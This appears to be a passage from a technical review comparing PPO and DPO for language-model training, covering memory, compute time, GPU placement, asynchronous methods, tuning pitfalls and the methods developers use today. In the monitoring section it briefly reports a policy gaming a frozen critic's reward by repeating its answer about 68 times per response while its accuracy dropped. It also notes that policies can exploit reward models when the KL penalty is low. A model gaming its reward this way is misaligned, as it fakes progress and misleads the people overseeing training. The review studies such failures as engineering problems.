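| *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* | Labels | Graded score for a whole structure | Online DPO over offline DPO |
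| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | Comparisons | Terminal reward, graded | DPO, slightly |
| Tulu 2.5 | Comparisons | Terminal reward, graded | PPO, slightly |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Comparisons | Terminal reward, graded | PPO |
| Xu and colleagues, code | None of the three; same training problems | Terminal reward, often rare success | PPO at 13 and 34 billion parameters |
| *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)* | Comparisons | Terminal reward | PPO |
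| Student project, TextWorld | None of the three | Rare success | DPO, with demonstrations |
| *Target Policy Optimization* | Prompts or interactions | Terminal reward, increasingly rare success | No comparison with DPO |

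## The engineering cost of the extra networks

PPO's reward model and critic take up memory, lengthen every round of training and add settings that a team can get wrong. These drawbacks remain even on tasks where the extra networks don't improve the policy and DPO does equally well.

### Memory for four networks

Training a network takes far more memory than running it. Under the standard estimate in *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024), each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for its value, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the Adam optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages based on its gradients. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its value. A network with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen.

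| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
| Critic-free method with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 112 GB |

These totals are calculated rather than measured, and they leave out activations (the intermediate results a network keeps for calculating gradients) and the cache it uses to generate text. PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, and the critic accounts for 112 of the extra 126 GB. Some software keeps gradients at 4 bytes instead of 2, which raises PPO's total to 280 GB and DPO's to 140 GB.

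Lambert estimates that storing the reference probabilities cuts DPO's peak memory by about 50%. The calculated saving is only 11% when DPO trains the whole policy. It would be near 50% only if the frozen reference model took up about half the memory, which can happen when developers train only a small part of the policy.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, measured part of the critic's memory use while training a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO on eight GPUs. Freezing the critic reduced peak memory by 9.4 GB per GPU. The calculated reduction was 7.0 GB, and they attribute the other 2.4 GB to activations from the critic's updates.

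The generation cache can take up as much memory as a network. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that every layer stores a key vector and a value vector for each token it has processed. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 0.5 MB per token. Generating 64 responses at once, each 2,000 tokens long including the prompt, takes about 67 GB. Generating fewer at a time needs less memory but takes longer. DPO doesn't need this cache during training.

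*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on machines with eight H100 GPUs. Its software split gradients and optimizer data among the GPUs but kept a full copy of every network's parameters on each one. By the same arithmetic, the four networks would take about 79 of each GPU's 80 GB before any activations. The researchers moved the reward model and the reference model to CPU memory, which would free about 28 GB per GPU.

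### Ways to shrink the critic

The critic can be smaller than the policy. With a 1-billion-parameter critic, PPO's total memory use falls from 252 to 156 GB. The smaller critic may lose little accuracy, because Shan and colleagues found that critics with 0.6 billion parameters predicted a fixed policy's success about as well as critics with 14 billion. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its critic had 6 billion, so at 16 bytes per trained parameter the critic would take up about 3% of the memory.

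*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers sometimes pair a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and critic. This setup needs about 1,390 GB of memory, including 1,120 GB for the critic. A large reward model needs fairly little memory if it is kept frozen, but starting the critic as a copy of it means training a network of the same size.

The policy and the critic can also share every layer except the output layer. The critic then adds a few thousand parameters, and PPO needs about 140 GB of memory, the same as a critic-free method. But training the critic also changes the layers that generate text, so developers have to balance two losses.

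Adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train while the rest of the network stays frozen. If an adapter has 1% as many parameters as the network, the policy and the critic each take about 15 GB instead of 112 GB. Switching off the policy's adapter gives the reference model, and switching off the critic's adapter gives the reward model if the critic started as a copy of it. Without separate copies of these models, PPO needs about 30 GB and DPO about 15 GB.

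Measured savings have been smaller. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), adapters performed as well as ordinary training but reduced peak memory by only 20% to 26% during reinforcement learning. Activations and generation caches probably explain much of the difference, since adapters do little to shrink them.

Developers can also stop training a critic once it predicts well. Li, Li and colleagues froze theirs after 800 rounds of PPO and used its final prediction as the reward for further training, after correcting it for a bias against long responses and converting it to pass or fail. Each round then took 28% less time. Accuracy averaged 47.2% to 47.4%, compared with 48.3% for PPO that kept training its critic on checked answers. But the critic had already learned from about 560,000 checked responses, so the method saves labels and compute only after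 the critic is frozen.

### Where the time goes

Generation is slow because the policy generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the parameters from memory for each token. Reading 14 GB of parameters at 2 TB per second takes 7 milliseconds, so a 4,000-token response takes at least 28 seconds. Generating other responses in parallel doesn't shorten this time. The reward model, critic and reference model can each process a finished response in a single pass.

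The share of training time spent on generation depends on the setup, especially response length. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts it at more than 68% for PPO with four networks. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a code model and 91% for a maths model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with 32,000 tokens or more. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% on tasks with fairly short responses and 58% on a version with long chains of reasoning. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of generation for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

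The PPO runs of Li, Li and colleagues show how much time the critic adds. Each round used 1,024 responses of up to 5,120 tokens. The times are medians, so they don't add up exactly.

| Phase | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Generating responses | 181 |
| Calculating the policy's probabilities for them | 43 |
| Critic's predictions | 38 |
| Policy update | 160 |
| Critic update | 151 |
| Advantages and moving weights | 6 |
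| Whole round | 582 |

The critic took 189 seconds, about a third of each round. The runs had no reward model, because a program checked the answers, and no reference model, because there was no KL penalty. If each of those networks added one pass of about 40 seconds, a round of ordinary RLHF would take around 660 seconds, and the three extra networks would account for about 40% of it. This is close to an earlier measurement by Sheng and colleagues, in which generating with the policy and training it took 58.9% of the time and everything else took the other 41%.

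The critic takes a smaller share of training time when responses are longer. If generation takes 91% of the time, even doubling the remaining 9% to add a critic would lengthen training by only about a tenth. The critic therefore adds the least time, proportionally, on the long tasks where Wei and colleagues found it most useful. On short chat responses, it adds proportionally more time and probably saves fewer rollouts.

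### Placing the networks on GPUs

Developers usually generate responses with one program and update the policy with another. *Jet-RL* (2026) points out that the new weights must be moved to the generation program after every update, or the responses will come from an outdated policy. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, that means moving 140 GB each round. Sheng and colleagues cite a case in which the transfer took up to 36% of a round because generation and training ran on different GPUs.

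The two programs can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. If one calculates 0.10 and the other 0.11, PPO's probability ratio is 1.1 before any update, which is halfway to the usual clipping limit of 1.2.

Training systems have placed the four networks differently. Sheng and colleagues compared their system, released as verl, with the 2024 versions of three others.

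| System | Placement |
|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | All networks share the same GPUs and take turns |
| OpenRLHF | Each network has its own GPUs, with two copies of the policy's weights |
| NeMo-Aligner | Policy and reference model on one group of GPUs, critic and reward model on another |
| verl | Any of these arrangements, chosen by a search |

With 16 to 64 GPUs, sharing the GPUs was fastest because every GPU had work in every phase. With more GPUs, separating the networks so they could run in parallel became better. For 13-billion-parameter networks on 128 GPUs, the best plan assigned 64 GPUs to the policy, 32 to the critic and 16 each to the reward model and the reference model. When the critic and the reward model had 70 billion parameters, the best plan assigned 64 GPUs to the critic, and the other three networks shared the rest.

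In the PPO tests, verl processed on average 3.25 times as many tokens per second as OpenRLHF and 3.67 times as many as DeepSpeed-Chat. Both competitors may have improved since. The tests also forced every response to the same length, so they didn't measure the wait for the longest response, which is one of the main delays in practice.

### Training without waiting

In synchronous training, every GPU waits until the last response is finished. Asynchronous training lets generation and updates run at the same time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that this makes PPO about 1.4 times as fast for a 70-billion-parameter model. However, the policy may then learn from responses it generated before its latest updates, a problem called policy lag. Some systems even replace the weights mid-response, so several versions of the policy each write part of it.

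GRPO fits asynchronous training badly because it compares each response with the average of its group, so the whole group has to finish first. If seven of eight responses to a prompt finish in 5 minutes and the last takes 50, the seven wait for 45 minutes while the policy keeps changing. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (SAO; Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by generating one response per prompt and training on it as soon as it is finished. A single response has no group average, so SAO uses a critic instead.

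Much of the method is designed to make that critic reliable. Hou and colleagues pretrain it on a large dataset, update it twice for every policy update and freeze its attention layers, where training had been unstable. When the policy uses tools, the advantage calculation skips the text they return, because the policy didn't write it. To limit the effect of policy lag, SAO ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since generation. The maths runs kept only tokens with a probability ratio between 0.7 and 6.

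The table shows accuracy in percent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Every method trained on 128 responses per batch.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | – |
| GRPO with SAO's token filter | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
| Single responses with a running average instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 | – |
| SAO, one critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 | – |
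| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |

Most of SAO's lead over plain GRPO came from the token filter, which GRPO can use too. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and its scores are from before the collapse. With the filter, GRPO trailed SAO by about 4 points on the two maths tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the difference was 14 tasks, which could easily be chance. There is better evidence for the critic in the single-response runs, which did much worse when a running average replaced it.

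Hou and colleagues caution that these results may not carry over to smaller models, shorter responses or ordinary RLHF. They haven't released their pretrained critic. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a 4-billion-parameter model without a pretrained critic. On maths problems, the method trailed GRPO by 11.1 percentage points after 200 updates and by 1.7 after 500. On maths with a programming tool, it trailed by 6.0 points after 100 updates and led by 1.4 after 500.

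The slow start came from the critic. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the critic's training targets that its predictions account for, and it is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. It was about −3 on maths and −5 on tool use when policy updates began. Bai and colleagues therefore start by sampling groups of responses and computing advantages as GRPO does, then switch to single responses once the critic predicts well enough. They report that this matches or beats GRPO early on and gives better results later.

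### Why PPO is hard to get right

PPO trains two networks, the policy and the critic, that depend on each other. A poor critic gives the policy bad advantages, and every change in the policy makes the critic's predictions slightly out of date. Different mistakes can therefore look alike, and a run may go well for hundreds of updates before it fails.

| Setting | What can go wrong | What to monitor |
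|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate, clipping limit, updates per batch | Output becomes repetitive or increasingly random | Entropy (how spread out the next-token probabilities are), share of clipped tokens |
| Critic's learning rate, starting weights and λ | Advantages are mostly noise, or responses shrink | Explained variance, response length |
| KL coefficient β | Too low: the policy exploits the reward model. Too high: it barely changes | KL divergence, human judgements of new responses |
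| Batch size, scaling of rewards and advantages | Progress is erratic or stops | Gradient size, score on held-out prompts |
| Maximum response length | Many responses stop before the end | Share of unfinished responses |

Li, Li and colleagues found that the number of updates per batch made the biggest difference. With 2 to 16 updates per batch, entropy either fell towards zero or kept rising. With a single update on the whole batch, training stayed stable for hundreds of rounds. But a single update is applied to the same policy that generated the responses, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping never takes effect. This reduces PPO to a basic policy-gradient method with a critic, which uses each rollout only once, although PPO introduced clipping to make reusing rollouts safe.

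Small programming choices can also make a training run fail. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists more than 20 such choices, including whether to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability on each pass. PPO's ratios of new to old token probabilities then differ from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

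Another mistake keeps the model from learning when to stop. Training software pads short responses with filler tokens and excludes the filler from the loss. Many programs used the end-of-text token as filler, so they also excluded the real end of each response during supervised fine-tuning, and the model often kept writing. Using a separate filler token solved this.

The reward model's output is also meaningful only at the end-of-text token. In one example, a summary that scored 0.65 at the end got −4.87 at its first token, and outputs before the end were almost always negative. So a program that reads the score one token too early can penalize a good response. This pattern also helps explain why Yuan and colleagues had trouble with critics copied from reward models.

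With these details right, the reproduction didn't need extensive tuning. It used one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, and ran each model size with four random seeds. Its 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Summaries are short, though, so these results are weak evidence of how much tuning long reasoning would need.

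*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends checking that the average reward rises and then levels off, that the KL divergence stays between 3 and 10, and that responses don't keep getting longer. Those checks can miss serious failures. In one run by Li, Li and colleagues that used a frozen critic's graded score as the reward, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from about 21% to 29% and then fell to 16%. Entropy barely changed, and the average score stayed close to the true success rate, but the model went from stating its answer twice per response to about 68 times. Tests on held-out problems showed the decline, but someone had to read the responses to find out what was happening.

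High explained variance can also be misleading. After reading only 256 tokens, the same critic distinguished successful responses from failed ones very well across different problems, but hardly better than chance among responses to the same problem. It had learned which problems were hard, much like the critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested. Developers should therefore also test how well a critic ranks responses to the same problem.

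### The smaller burden of tuning DPO

DPO has fewer settings than PPO, mainly $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Even so, DPO wasn't easy to use at first. Lambert recalls that after the paper came out in May 2023, researchers took until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked well.

With DPO, most of the remaining work is choosing the data, which made more difference than $\beta$ or the batch size in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The loss can fall even as the preferred responses become less likely, a problem called likelihood displacement, so developers should also track the probability of those responses. They have to generate test responses separately, because DPO training never produces any.

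DPO needs less computation than PPO, which makes mistakes easier to fix. Processing a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. DPO therefore needs about 8 per token, including the reference model's pass. PPO needs about 20, excluding generation, if all four networks are the same size and each batch gets one update. Suppose responses have 500 tokens, DPO makes one pass over 10,000 pairs, and PPO trains on 200,000 rollouts. PPO then needs about 25 times as much computation, plus whatever generation takes, so a team could run DPO with 25 different settings using less computation than one PPO run.

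### What developers use now

DPO remains common in openly released models, often alongside reinforcement learning. Lambert lists several recent examples. Li, Li and colleagues list reasoning models trained without a critic. Hou and colleagues report that SAO was part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

| Model | Reported method |
|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 (Hugging Face, 2025) | DPO after supervised fine-tuning |
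| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | DPO after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2 (Liquid AI, 2025) | A length-adjusted DPO, partly on fresh responses, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA, 2025) | DPO combined with a related loss, on data that a reward model scored |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, and models from Moonshot AI and MiniMax (2025) | Reinforcement learning without a critic |
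| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, 2026) | Reinforcement learning with a critic, through SAO |

Developers who have moved away from critics still use reward models, because a critic-free method needs something to score its responses. For maths and code, a program can do this without using GPU memory or requiring human comparisons. Scoring tone or helpfulness usually requires a reward model or a language model acting as judge. Shan and colleagues attribute the decline of PPO-style training to the difficulty and cost of training an accurate critic, and neither problem affects a frozen reward model.

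Human comparisons also play a smaller part in these pipelines than in InstructGPT's. Lambert says that most modern DPO uses labels from a strong language model. Olmo 3's developers paired responses from a large model, such as Qwen3 32B, with responses from a much smaller one, such as Qwen3 0.6B, and assumed that the larger model's were better, so no one had to judge the pairs. For a team that works this way, the number of comparisons is hardly a constraint, and the cost of generating responses and running the networks matters more.

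OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full training recipes for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell which of those models use DPO or a critic. Lambert suspects that DPO is less common among the largest developers because they have the engineers to run methods that are harder to operate but perform better.
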